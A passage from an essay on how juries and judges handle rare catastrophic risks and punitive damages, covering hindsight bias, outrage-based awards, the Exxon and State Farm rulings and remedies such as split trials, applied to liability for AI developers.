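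Either side could use such documents after an accident. A plaintiff would present a safety case as proof that the developer knew of the danger, and the developer would present it as proof of care. A critical outside review would help the plaintiff if the developer had ignored it, and the defence if the developer had changed its plans in response.

Jurors' reactions to a safety case might depend on which explanation of Viscusi's results is right. A safety case can argue that a risk is low without putting a price on anyone's life, so jurors should find it less offensive than Ford's calculation if they object to the price. They could find it just as bad if they object to a company going ahead when it knew people might die.

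Suppose a developer estimates a 1-in-100,000 chance per year that its AI agent will disable hospital systems and kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, or about $91,000 at $9.1 million a life. The developer decides against a safeguard that would cost $2 million a year, and the Hand formula clearly supports that decision. If the accident then happens, the plaintiffs' lawyer can tell the jury that the company would not spend $2,000 for each person who died.

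The low probability may not reassure jurors. Feigenson describes another of Viscusi's experiments, about an airline that had declined to spend $2,000 repairing a cargo door. Every version had an expected loss of $1,500, but the risk ranged from a 1-in-10 chance of $15,000 in damage to a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that killed 290 people. Between 74% and 78% of participants favoured punitive damages when the accident damaged only property, and about 95% did when people died. This suggests that a one-in-a-million estimate will not protect a developer after a disaster, though it doesn't show that participants ignored the odds, because the deadly accidents were also the least likely ones.

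### Writing less down, or acting on it

If juries punish companies for analysing risks, companies have a reason to analyse less. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of an accident that would lead to a $100 million award, and a written analysis would raise the award to $150 million, roughly the ratio Feigenson reports for geometric means. Without an analysis, its expected liability is $2 million. An analysis could turn out in two ways:

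- It reveals a $400,000 safeguard that cuts the chance of an accident to 0.5%. The developer installs it, and its total expected cost falls to $1.15 million.
- It finds only a $3 million safeguard, which the developer rejects. Its expected liability is now $3 million, because it has a document showing that it knew.

The developer gains $850,000 in the first case and loses $1 million in the second, so it should do the analysis only if it thinks the chance of finding the cheap safeguard is above about 54%. If the analysis did not affect the award, the developer would risk only the cost of the study.

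GM is a later example of a company putting less about risk in writing. In 2014 it recalled cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting the power and possibly disabling the airbags. An internal memo had told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "catastrophic" and "apocalyptic". Viscusi found no sign in GM's 315-page investigation that anyone had weighed the risk from the switch against the cost of a recall. A Cato Institute review of his later book traces the reluctance to make such comparisons to the Pinto case. Viscusi also suspects that fear of lawsuits played a part, but accepts that the causal link is unknown.

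Avoiding the analysis probably hurt GM. In 2007 it estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. At $9.1 million per death, preventing the 13 deaths it first acknowledged would have been worth $118 million, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. These figures include deaths GM could not have counted in 2007, but a serious study might have shown that the danger was growing.

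The threat of punishment can also push a company to act on what it finds. Once a developer has written down that a safeguard would prevent a serious harm at modest cost, it will find leaving the safeguard out very hard to defend. The threat works best when the developer cannot avoid the analysis, such as when a regulator requires it. Even then, the developer might use vaguer language or leave its worst estimates out of the report. Viscusi would reduce that temptation by giving sound analyses legal protection.

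In Viscusi's experiment, 85% of participants also wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. An AI developer that wrote no risk report would still have test logs, staff messages and perhaps an outside evaluator's findings. A plaintiff could use those to show what the developer knew, and the developer would have no record of why it went ahead.

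## How do jurors turn outrage into a sum of money?

A jury that decides to punish a company must also name an amount. In every version of Viscusi's car experiment, large majorities wanted to punish the company, but the median award varied between versions from $1 million to $10 million. In the late 1990s Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein studied the source of such differences. According to their outrage model, jurors mostly agree about how badly a defendant behaved but have no shared way of converting that judgment into dollars.

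### The outrage model

In the model, a juror first feels some degree of outrage at what the defendant did. That outrage and the harm the plaintiff suffered determine how severely the juror wants to punish. The juror then translates this wish into a sum of money, which also depends on the company's size, because an amount that would hurt a small firm may look trivial for a large one.

In *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade tested the model on 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person judged ten cases in which an injured customer had already won $200,000 in compensation from a company. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. A second group rated how much the company should be punished, on the same scale, and a third named an amount of punitive damages.

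On average, groups of people from different backgrounds ranked the cases in almost the same order. The average punishment ratings of men and women, rich and poor, and different ethnic and age groups typically had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Women were slightly more severe than men, by about a third of a point. Individuals within each group still differed.

Dollar awards were far less consistent than punishment ratings. The researchers simulated juries by drawing twelve people's answers to a case at random and taking the median as the verdict. They did this for all 28 versions of the cases, then repeated it with fresh draws. The correlation between two sets of verdicts was 0.89 for punishment ratings but only 0.42 for dollar amounts. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in one set that the other can predict, which is 79% for punishment and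 18% for dollars. In the case with the highest punishment rating, the median verdict was $2 million, and 95% of the simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million.

That case also shows the third step. When the defendant was a medium-sized company instead of a large one, the median award fell from $2 million to $900,000, while the punishment rating barely changed (from 5.14 to 5.03). *Shared outrage and erratic awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) also reports that the company's size and the degree of harm strongly affected awards.

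Sunstein and colleagues trace the problem to the dollar scale, which starts at zero and has no upper limit. Psychologists see the same pattern when they ask people to rate the loudness of tones with any numbers they like. One listener calls a tone 10 and another calls it 200. If the next tone seems two and a half times as loud to both, they answer 25 and 500. Their numbers differ by a factor of twenty even though they agree on how much louder the second tone is. The differences shrink greatly if the experimenter first plays a reference tone and gives it a number, known as a modulus. Jurors setting punitive damages have no modulus, because nobody tells them how much to award for a typical reckless act.

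A smaller difficulty is that jurors see only one case. People who judge a case in isolation tend to place it near the middle of a scale, so they distinguish less between mild and serious misconduct. Jurors in the first lawsuit over a new kind of AI accident would have especially little to compare it with.

The agreement about punishment may not extend to other kinds of cases. Sunstein and colleagues warn that people might disagree more about discrimination or environmental damage. Every case in the experiment also involved a plaintiff who had been hurt, and the model treats harm as something the plaintiff suffered. The experiment therefore can't show whether jurors would agree about punishing a company that had only risked a catastrophe.

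### What happens when jurors talk to each other

The simulated juries never met. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested the effect of discussion by recruiting 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, and forming 509 juries, nearly all of six members. Each jury considered one of fifteen injury cases. Participants watched an actor read the case, read it themselves, and privately wrote down either a punitive award or a punishment rating from 0 to 8. They then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. Afterwards they repeated the private judgment and the discussion using the other scale. In every case, the plaintiff had received $200,000 in compensation and the defendant made annual profits of $100 million to $200 million.

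The table compares private judgments with jury verdicts in six of the cases.

| Case | Average punishment rating: individuals | Average punishment rating: juries | Median award: individuals | Median award: juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaman hurt when a molten sulphur container failed | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1.5 million | $10 million |
| Child swallowed many allergy pills | 5.15 | 5.28 | $1 million | $4 million |
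| Worker made anaemic by benzene | 4.42 | 4.64 | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Driver hit by a train at a crossing | 4.05 | 4.18 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Secretary ill from a computer monitor's radiation | 2.56 | 1.93 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Woman hurt her back using an exercise video | 1.48 | 1.38 | $0 | $0 |

Discussion made severe judgments more severe and lenient ones more lenient, a pattern psychologists call group polarisation. The researchers named the rise in large awards the "severity shift". In the sulphur case, the punishment rating rose by only 0.3 points, but the median award was almost seven times higher. Dollar awards in the mild cases changed little because an award cannot fall below zero.

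The more severely a jury's members wanted to punish before deliberating, the more often the jury awarded more than the median amount its members had originally wanted. Every jury whose members had an average punishment rating of 7 or above did so. About a fifth of all juries awarded at least as much as their harshest member had originally wanted.

Schkade and colleagues offer two explanations, both supported by earlier research on groups. People may adjust their positions after hearing the others because they don't want to seem less concerned about a badly injured plaintiff. A group that leans towards punishment will also produce more arguments for it than against it, so each member hears new reasons to go further.

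Discussion also made the awards vary more. The standard deviation of jury verdicts was $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the medians of the same jurors' private awards. Schkade and colleagues found that this was mainly because the awards were larger, and larger sums vary more. Unpredictable discussions contributed only slightly.

How erratic the juries look depends on the measure. In dollars, differences between the cases explained only 10% of the variation in jury awards. On a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from $100,000 to $1 million as equal to one from $1 million to $10 million, they explained 54%, about the same as for punishment ratings. The figure for individuals was 31%. So the juries distinguished between the cases reasonably well in proportional terms, and a few enormous awards account for much of the variation in dollars. But defendants pay in dollars, and juries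 that agree on "substantial" punishment may award very different sums. Among the 90 juries that chose that rating, the middle 80% of awards ran from $200,000 to $5 million, and the largest was $100 million.

The half-hour limit affects what we can learn about real trials from the experiment. The main analysis left out 108 juries that failed to reach a verdict on one or both scales, although including their available answers gave the same pattern. Jurors who had sat through weeks of evidence might also be harder for other jurors to persuade.

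### The number the plaintiff asks for

Without an agreed scale, jurors are likely to use whatever number is available. Sunstein and colleagues describe another experiment, by Hastie, Schkade and Payne, in which people awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more. They think the request acts as an anchor, raising the award without making jurors more eager to punish. Awards in the same experiment were also larger when the plaintiff came from the jurors' own community, which the researchers attribute to a stronger wish to punish on behalf of a neighbour.

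A plaintiff's request for a specific sum can partly serve as a modulus, because it gives all the jurors the same reference point. But the plaintiff's lawyer chooses the number and has an incentive to make it high. Vidmar objects that many of the punitive damages experiments left out the defendant's reply, which in a real trial could include a much lower figure. Requests may therefore have a larger effect in those experiments than in court.

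In a case about a threatened catastrophe, the plaintiff's lawyer could tell jurors that a nationwide failure of the water supply would cost $100 billion. That could make $1 billion seem modest, even if the client had lost only one day's business. No one has tested an anchor of this kind.

### Punishment and the chance of getting away with it

Economists have a formula that would give jurors a modulus. Suppose a company causes a loss H but has to pay for it only a fraction q of the time, because some victims never discover the cause or never sue. If it pays D whenever it is caught, its average payment is q × D. To make that equal to the harm, the court should set

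D = H / q.

Compensation already covers the harm, H, so punitive damages should be H / q − H, where q is the probability that the company has to pay. When the company always pays, q is 1 and punitive damages are zero. When it pays half the time, total damages should be twice the compensation. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell drafted a jury instruction based on this reasoning.

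Here q is the chance of having to pay once harm has happened, not the chance of the harm itself. A company that creates a one-in-a-million risk of a $1 billion loss, and would certainly pay for it, has an expected liability of $1,000. That equals the expected harm, so the rarity of the accident is no reason to add punitive damages. If the company couldn't afford to pay in full, its expected liability would be less than the expected harm, which is why some writers propose punitive damages for uninsurable AI risks.

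In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (1999), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested whether jurors reason this way without being told to. They gave 699 people in Phoenix three injury cases, each with $200,000 in compensation. Participants read that companies in similar situations pay in 1 in 5, 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 cases. The table compares their awards with the amounts the formula gives.

| Chance that the company pays | Total payment under the formula | Punitive part under the formula | Average punitive award |
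|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $1 million | $800,000 | $1.01 million |
| 1 in 10 | $2 million | $1.8 million | $973,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $20 million | $19.8 million | $894,000 |

(The averages are geometric means.) The small differences between the awards could easily be due to chance, and they run in the wrong direction. Participants came close to the formula at 1 in 5, presumably by accident, but at 1 in 100 they awarded less than a twentieth of what it required.

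They may not have seen why the figure mattered. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where deterrence theory is a standard part of the first year. The students read about a construction worker who had won $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages from a grossly reckless employer. The judge cancelled the punitive award because the worker had been certain to sue and recover his losses. This decision follows from the formula, but 84% of the students disagreed with it.

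Schkade and colleagues also describe earlier work by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov on injuries from vaccines and birth control pills. In one version of a case, a larger penalty would push the company to make a safer product. In another, it would lead the company to stop production and leave less safe products on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both. Penalties also stayed the same when they could not influence anyone's future behaviour, because the punishment would be secret and the company was insured and about to close.

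Giving jurors the formula doesn't seem to solve the problem. They would have to divide the compensation by the chance that the company pays, then subtract the compensation. For a $200,000 loss and a 25% chance, that means $800,000 minus $200,000, or $600,000. Viscusi (2000), in *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, asked 353 jury-eligible citizens to apply such formulas, and only a small minority reached the correct amounts. When a plaintiff's lawyer suggested a figure, or participants learned of media coverage of similar awards, they abandoned the formula and based their awards on those numbers instead. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, again found mock jurors unwilling or unable to follow model instructions for efficient awards.

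Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the award. Feigenson complains that the research programme treats deterrence as the goal and ignores retribution, although US law recognises both. A juror who thinks a company deserves a certain punishment has no reason to change it because other victims didn't sue. The experiments give good evidence that jurors punish for retribution. They also suggest that jurors will not calculate a deterrent, even if a policy relies on them to do so.

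The deterrent effect of punitive damages is uncertain. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared the four states that did not allow them with the rest of the country. Between 1988 and 1992, those four had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, and the others had about 13.5. Viscusi found no sign of a deterrent effect after adjusting for differences such as income and industry. But four states make a small comparison group, and large national companies may follow the same safety policy in every state. Routine chemical accidents are also a poor guide to how companies treat a remote risk of disaster.

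### What real juries award

Critics of the experiments reply that real punitive awards are rare and usually modest. Vidmar and Mary Rose examined 270 punitive awards made in Florida between 1988 and 2000. The median was about $152,000, and punitive damages were typically 0.7 times the compensation. More than half of the awards involved drunk driving, fraud or assault, and only 20 involved product liability. The twenty largest awards were less alarming than they looked, because in six the defendant had no lawyer, and at least half of the twenty led to a reduced payment or none.

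Vidmar cites a 1997 study in which Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found a strong correlation between punitive and compensatory damages in real awards. Jurors may be using the compensation as their modulus.

That finding is compatible with the experiments. Eisenberg and colleagues predicted the logarithm of the award, and Sunstein and colleagues accept that logarithms of awards are fairly predictable. But a small error in the logarithm can be a large error in dollars. If a prediction of $1 million is off by a factor of ten, the actual award is $100,000 or $10 million. The experiments also fixed compensation at $200,000, so compensation, the strongest known predictor of punitive damages, could not explain any differences between awards. In court, compensation runs from a few dollars to many millions, so punitive damages can follow it closely overall and still vary widely between similar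 cases. *Punitive Damages* (2002), the book in which Sunstein, Hastie, Payne, Schkade and Viscusi collected their experiments, describes two identical suits against BMW in Alabama. The same judge heard both, but one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded nothing.

The court data are therefore reassuring about ordinary cases but less so about an AI disaster, which would resemble the rare, very large cases where awards are hardest to predict.

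### Exxon's money and the Supreme Court

Exxon had a direct interest in these findings because it was fighting a jury's award of $5 billion in punitive damages. The award followed a 1989 accident in which its tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil, after a captain who had been drinking left the bridge before a difficult turn. While contesting the award, Exxon helped pay for the Texas study, the deliberation experiment, the Phoenix deterrence study and Viscusi's comparison of states. The researchers acknowledged the support in print, and Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade added that Exxon bore no responsibility for their conclusions. Vidmar notes that Exxon then cited the research in its appeal.

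Feigenson later reviewed the work and judged that the errors the team had measured in jurors seemed real, but that the team repeatedly presented them in ways that made juries look worse, partly by neglecting data from actual trials. Vidmar criticized the design of the experiments more harshly. The evidence for the outrage model is still fairly strong because the Arizona study reproduced the Texas results with new participants and fuller case materials, although the same team ran both studies.

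The dispute reached the Supreme Court when it reviewed the Alaskan award, which an appeals court had cut to $2.5 billion. In a footnote, Justice David Souter listed several of the studies and wrote that because Exxon had partly funded the research, "we decline to rely on it", according to Litigation and Trial's *SCOTUS Brings the Hammer Down on Sunstein for Selling Out* (2008). The majority in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) nevertheless reached a similar conclusion from studies of real verdicts, holding that the real problem with punitive awards was their "stark unpredictability". Critics argued that Souter had said he was not relying on the experiments while adopting their approach, according to the ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected*.

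The Court limited punitive damages in maritime cases like this one to the amount of compensation, which reduced Exxon's to $507.5 million. It chose this 1:1 ratio because the median ratio in real cases was below 1:1 and Exxon's conduct was not exceptionally blameworthy.

Hersch and Viscusi argue in *Punitive Damages by Numbers* that a median is not a sound basis for an upper limit. If five awards have ratios of punitive to compensatory damages of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 3 and 9, the median is 0.7, and a 1:1 limit would cut the last two even if they were for much worse conduct. The Court's reasoning works only if judges can reliably tell which cases deserve above-median ratios. Eisenberg and two co-authors, whose data the Court had used, also protested that the Court had misapplied their work, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2009).

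### How ratio limits change extreme awards

Outside maritime law, the main limit on punitive damages comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). An insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver for the $50,000 his policy covered, and had wrongly assured him that his own assets were safe. He and his wife sued the insurer and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Court ruled the punitive award unconstitutional. It held that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and that the limit might be lower when the compensation was substantial.

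In the Phoenix experiment, a 9:1 limit would cap punitive damages at $1.8 million, on top of the $200,000 in compensation. In the allergy pill case, the middle 80% of jury verdicts ran from $1 million to $50 million. The limit would shrink that range to between $1 million and $1.8 million. It would also remove most of the variation among the highest verdicts and most of the severity shift.

The limit does not raise awards that are too low, and Sunstein and colleagues point out that federal judges cannot increase a jury's award. Limits also don't seem to make juries less willing to punish. McMichael and Viscusi (2017), in *The Punitive Damages Calculus*, found that state caps reduced the size of punitive awards but not how often courts made them.

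Ratio limits also conflict with the deterrence formula. Under the formula, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation is (1 − q) / q, where q is the probability that the company pays. That ratio stays at or below 9 only if the company pays at least 10% of the time. Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million partly by arguing that the insurer would face punishment in at most one in every 50,000 cases. Taken literally, that figure would have justified a total of $50 billion under the formula.

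For an AI developer, the limit would matter most when the actual loss is small. If the restaurant owner in the water outage lost $5,000, nine times that is $45,000, which would hardly influence a company deciding whether to risk a national failure. The Court does let judges consider the potential harm to the plaintiff as well as the actual harm, and a particularly outrageous act that causes only a small economic loss can justify a higher ratio. But under State Farm, courts may not punish a defendant for the hypothetical claims of people outside the lawsuit, and in a nationwide failure those people would suffer nearly all the harm.

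## Do judges, deliberation or better procedures reduce these errors?

Hastie and Viscusi considered juries erratic and proposed that judges decide punitive damages instead. But the railroad accident had shifted judges' estimates of the risk about as far as jurors', measured in odds. Research on other judges is similarly mixed. Supporters of juries reply that twelve people may correct each other as they deliberate. Several psychologists have looked for procedures that would help either judges or jurors.

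### Judges and rare events

The judges in the 1999 survey made fewer errors than jurors in assessing damages, Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*. But they still erred on small chances of large losses, so Viscusi concluded that judges need help from expert risk analysts in complex cases.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001, *Inside the Judicial Mind*) gave 167 federal magistrate judges several short problems, one of which shows a way judges can go wrong. In it, a barrel broke loose at a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers there secured barrels carelessly 1 time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel had a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one had a 1% chance. The judges had to estimate how likely it was that carelessness had caused the accident.

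Out of 100,000 barrels, workers would secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those would fall. Of the 99,900 secured properly, 999 would fall. So 90 of the 1,089 fallen barrels, or 8.3%, would have been secured carelessly. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range (0–25%), but about as many chose the range above 75%. Those who chose the higher range had probably confused the chance that a carelessly secured barrel falls with the chance that a fallen barrel was carelessly secured. The judges still did fairly well compared with doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem.

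Judges are also susceptible to anchoring when they set damages. In another of the problems, some judges first ruled on a meritless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000. They then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the motion. In a later experiment by the same three researchers, judges who knew that the plaintiff had demanded $10 million in settlement talks awarded a median of $1 million, compared with $700,000 for the rest. Having judges instead of juries set damages would therefore not stop a lawyer's talk of a $100 billion disaster from influencing awards.

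### Judges who know the outcome

Guthrie and colleagues tested judges for hindsight bias using a prisoner's lawsuit. A court had dismissed his claim and penalised him for bringing it, and he had appealed. They told each judge one of three outcomes of the appeal, then asked which outcome had been most likely beforehand.

| Result the judges learned | Said a lesser penalty was most likely | Said upholding the penalty was most likely | Said cancelling the penalty was most likely |
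|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser penalty | 38.6% | 40.4% | 21.1% |
| Penalty upheld | 7.4% | 81.5% | 11.1% |
| Penalty cancelled | 20.4% | 27.8% | 51.9% |

If knowing the result had made no difference, the percentages of people who chose the result they had learned (38.6%, 81.5% and 51.9%) would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 172%.

Oeberst and Goeckenjan tested judgments of negligence directly, rather than predictions of an appeal, in an experiment summarised by Palo Alto University. They gave a criminal negligence case to 84 German judges, most of them early in their careers, and told only some of them what harm had followed. Those who knew found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence, and the difference in foreseeability explained the difference in verdicts. But knowing the outcome did not make judges think that harm *in general* had been more foreseeable.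 This suggests that hindsight may make the particular accident seem more foreseeable without affecting how judges see other dangers, though the researchers warn that the two groups may have understood the general question differently.

The largest study of legal professionals, *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020), included 1,729 insolvency specialists. Most were lawyers, accountants and other practitioners, and only 73 were judges. All participants read about a struggling company whose new chief executive had proposed a risky rescue plan, and some also read that the company then went bankrupt.

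Specialists with years of experience investigating failed companies still showed hindsight bias in two experiments. In the first, those who knew about the bankruptcy put its earlier probability at 52%, compared with 48% for those who didn't. They also thought worse of the plan and held the chief executive more responsible. In the second, participants divided 100% between three possible outcomes. Those who knew about the bankruptcy gave it 42%, compared with 34% for those who didn't, a larger difference than is usual in hindsight research.

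Some participants may have been looking for someone to blame. Strohmaier and colleagues asked how strongly participants believed in free will, because people with a stronger belief tend to be more punitive. In the second experiment, knowing about the bankruptcy raised the estimates of strong believers by about 12 points and those of weak believers by less than 4. When the company survived, belief in free will did not affect the size of the bias.

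Judges did resist hindsight bias in a 2005 experiment by Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski. In the scenario, a police officer outside a rock concert thought he could smell methamphetamine in a parked car. Some judges had to decide whether to grant a warrant to search it. Others learned that the officer had searched without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and had to decide whether the evidence was admissible. In the first group, 23.9% of judges found sufficient grounds for a search, compared with 27.7% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

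The law on searches is full of detailed rules, which may explain why judges resist hindsight there and not in negligence cases. The rules give a judge something to work through besides an impression of the facts. Careful thought alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that hindsight bias comes from effortful reasoning about causes, as people look for whatever explains the outcome and overlook what pointed the other way. If the rules helped, judges should show less hindsight bias when asked whether a developer ran a specified safety test than when asked whether it took reasonable care, but no one has tried this comparison.

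*Judges Versus Jurors* (Dominioni, Desmet and Visscher, 2020) also found that judges were better than jurors at following rules. European courts let judges hear evidence about a defendant's character, and judges in the experiment applied the rules on such evidence correctly, while jurors didn't. Both groups made errors that came from their own beliefs about why people act as they do.

### What a group can correct

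All of these comparisons are between judges and individuals. MacCoun points out that a judge would replace a whole jury, and that research has found groups "somewhat less susceptible" to hindsight bias than individuals. Deliberation might therefore cancel any slight advantage judges have over a single juror.

A group can correct errors that differ from person to person, because high and low guesses can average out to about the right number. Hindsight shifts everyone's estimates in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove the error. In the drawbridge experiment, the average estimate of twelve people who all knew about the flood would still be about 13%, compared with the foresight group's 9%. To get closer to 9%, someone has to change the others' minds, for instance by describing how the winter might have passed without a flood.

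Voting can make a shared error worse. In that experiment, 24% of individuals judging beforehand would have hired the bridge operator, and 57% of those judging afterwards found the city liable. Suppose random juries of twelve adopted whatever view most of their members started with, and ties split evenly between the two views. Only 3% of juries judging beforehand would favour hiring the operator, but 68% of those judging afterwards would find the city liable. The gap would grow from 33 to 65 percentage points even if no individual became more biased. Real juries do more than count votes, so this calculation illustrates the danger rather than forecasting verdicts.

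Few researchers have studied hindsight bias in mock juries that deliberate. The drawbridge and railroad experiments recorded individual judgments. A project listed by Grantome planned to show groups of six a videotaped negligence trial, have them reach a verdict, and compare three remedies: a warning, a requirement to give reasons, and a split trial. Research on damages is less encouraging because discussion produced the severity shift in punitive awards. *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation* (Adams and Bourgeois, 2006) found that deliberation in a simulated product liability trial lowered compensatory awards when the injury was minor. Both results fit group polarisation.

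### Three remedies for hindsight

Kneer and Skoczeń tested remedies more thoroughly than anyone else in this literature, in ten online experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main scenario, a farmer houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She paid for flood protection in earlier years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, while in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the lodgings and drowns a worker and his two children.

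Participants rated how likely a flood had been and whether Ms. Russel had good reason to expect none. They also rated her negligence, recklessness, blame and deserved punishment. With no remedy, people who read about the deaths gave harsher ratings on all of these. Kneer and Skoczeń then tried three ways of shrinking the difference:

- Participants estimated the chance of a flood before learning how the story ended.
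- Participants read both endings and then learned which one had happened.
- Participants read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

The table gives the effect of the bad ending in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Rating | No remedy | Estimated the risk first | Read both endings | Expert gave 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | not significant | 0.10 |
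| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | not significant | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk first did little, apparently because people felt free to revise their estimate once they knew about the deaths. The other two remedies worked much better, including in a second set of experiments about a man who speeds through an intersection while testing a car. The outcome still affected punishment, whichever remedy the researchers used.

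Kneer and Skoczeń write that, when both stories are pooled, reading both endings reduced the outcome's effect on every rating, but their table shows no significant reduction for recklessness, the usual test for punitive damages. The outcome had not affected recklessness ratings much to begin with, so there was little to reduce. The remedy may also fail with professionals, since Conklin describes an earlier experiment in which asking practising state judges to think of alternative outcomes made no difference.

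The expert's figure brought the two groups into agreement, but their estimates were still inaccurate. More than half of the participants put the chance of a flood above 5%, although nobody had disputed the expert. In a contested trial, the other side would call an expert with a different number. Kneer and Skoczeń worry instead that experts have too much influence, and argue that courts should therefore insist on testimony in line with scientific consensus.

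Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments also bear on whether the hindsight effect is an error. The researchers showed 84 people both endings side by side, as the stories of two different farmers. About 80% gave nearly the same probability of a flood for both farmers. The researchers infer that people themselves don't think the outcome should matter, but I'm not persuaded by that inference.

Someone who reads that one of two identical farms flooded and the other had a dry season has the same evidence about both. They should therefore give both the same probability of flooding, even if a single flood is good evidence of danger.

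### Warnings from the judge and the defence

A warning is the easiest remedy, but the one in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge trial made no visible difference. Conklin suspected it came too late, after the participants had absorbed the story. In a 2021 experiment with 132 people, half read a warning before the facts of the case. They put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the others.

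That is a large drop, but Conklin's study had no foresight group, so it's unclear what the right answer was. The warning told people that they tend to overestimate such likelihoods. Anyone who believed it would lower their estimate whether or not they had been biased, so some may have overcorrected.

Forceful wording may matter as well as timing. Conklin reviews an experiment on lawsuits against auditors in which a plain description of hindsight bias had no effect, but a longer version reduced the bias. The longer version explained what the auditors could not have known and called it "certainly inappropriate and unfair" to use such information against them.

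Defence lawyers can give the warning themselves. Stallard and Worthington (1998), in *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, showed participants videotaped closing arguments from both sides of a commercial case, and found that hindsight bias fell when the defence argued against it. According to The Jury Expert (2013), the defence offered a plausible alternative to what happened, pointed out information that emerged only later, repeatedly returned jurors to the time before the event, and cautioned them against judging with hindsight. Because the lawyers did all of this together, we can't tell from the result which part worked. The alternative outcome is a good candidate, given Kneer and Skoczeń's results.

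### Splitting the trial

A court can also split (or bifurcate) the trial, so that jurors first decide liability from evidence about the defendant's conduct and hear about the extent of the damage only if they find the defendant liable. This addresses a problem that Greene describes, in which mock jurors use the severity of an injury when they decide who was at fault.

Matt Groebe reports in The Jury Expert on two experiments that adapted the drawbridge case for college students. In the first, 41% of a foresight group would have required the city to hire a bridge operator. Among mock jurors, 54% found the city liable when they read only the liability evidence, and 95% did when they also read about the full extent of the damage.

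Groebe concludes that splitting the trial essentially eliminated hindsight bias, because the gap between 41% and 54% was not statistically significant, but a gap of that size could still be real. Oddly, 95% found the city liable in the ordinary trial, compared with only 57% in the original experiment. The three groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought a flood was, so by the definitions used here, the split trial reduced an outcome effect rather than hindsight bias.

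In the second experiment, everyone read the split version, but some first read about a mild flood and imagined the most likely damage, while others first read about severe floods in Nashville and imagined the worst. Among those who imagined the most likely damage, 52% found the city liable, compared with 76% of those who imagined the worst. Jurors who aren't told how bad the harm was will imagine it for themselves, and their verdict may depend on what they imagine.

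Other researchers have also found that defendants win more often in split trials, though Groebe notes that juries that find liability award more. Adams and Bourgeois had 59 groups deliberate and found that deciding compensatory and punitive damages separately made compensatory awards less variable and very high ones less common. But hiding the size of the loss may not always help, since it hardly affected verdicts in the railroad experiment.

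Split trials also face practical objections. Conklin points out that jurors can guess that somebody was hurt, and may see the plaintiff arrive in a wheelchair. Witnesses may have to testify twice. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think split trials are impossible in German negligence prosecutions, partly because causing harm is an element of the offence. They suggest the smaller step of giving expert witnesses only the information the defendant had at the time. An expert could, for example, assess an AI developer's test results without knowing which accident followed, unless the accident had been in the news.

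### When there is no outcome to hide

These remedies mostly aim to undo the effect of knowing the outcome. When a catastrophe is only threatened, the errors to correct are dismissing the risk and being too alarmed by it. It is not clear that using judges would help, because the judges Viscusi studied still made errors about small chances of large losses. There is also little reason to expect deliberation to correct a mistake that most jurors share. It may make a frightened group more frightened or lead a dismissive one to ignore the risk.

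Warning jurors about hindsight would not help here, because there is no hindsight bias to correct, and it could do harm if they respond by lowering an estimate that was already too low. Asking jurors to estimate the risk first would be useful only where a smaller accident has happened. In the water utility case, they could estimate the chance of a national failure before hearing about the outage in one town, though Kneer and Skoczeń's results suggest that they would revise that estimate freely afterward.

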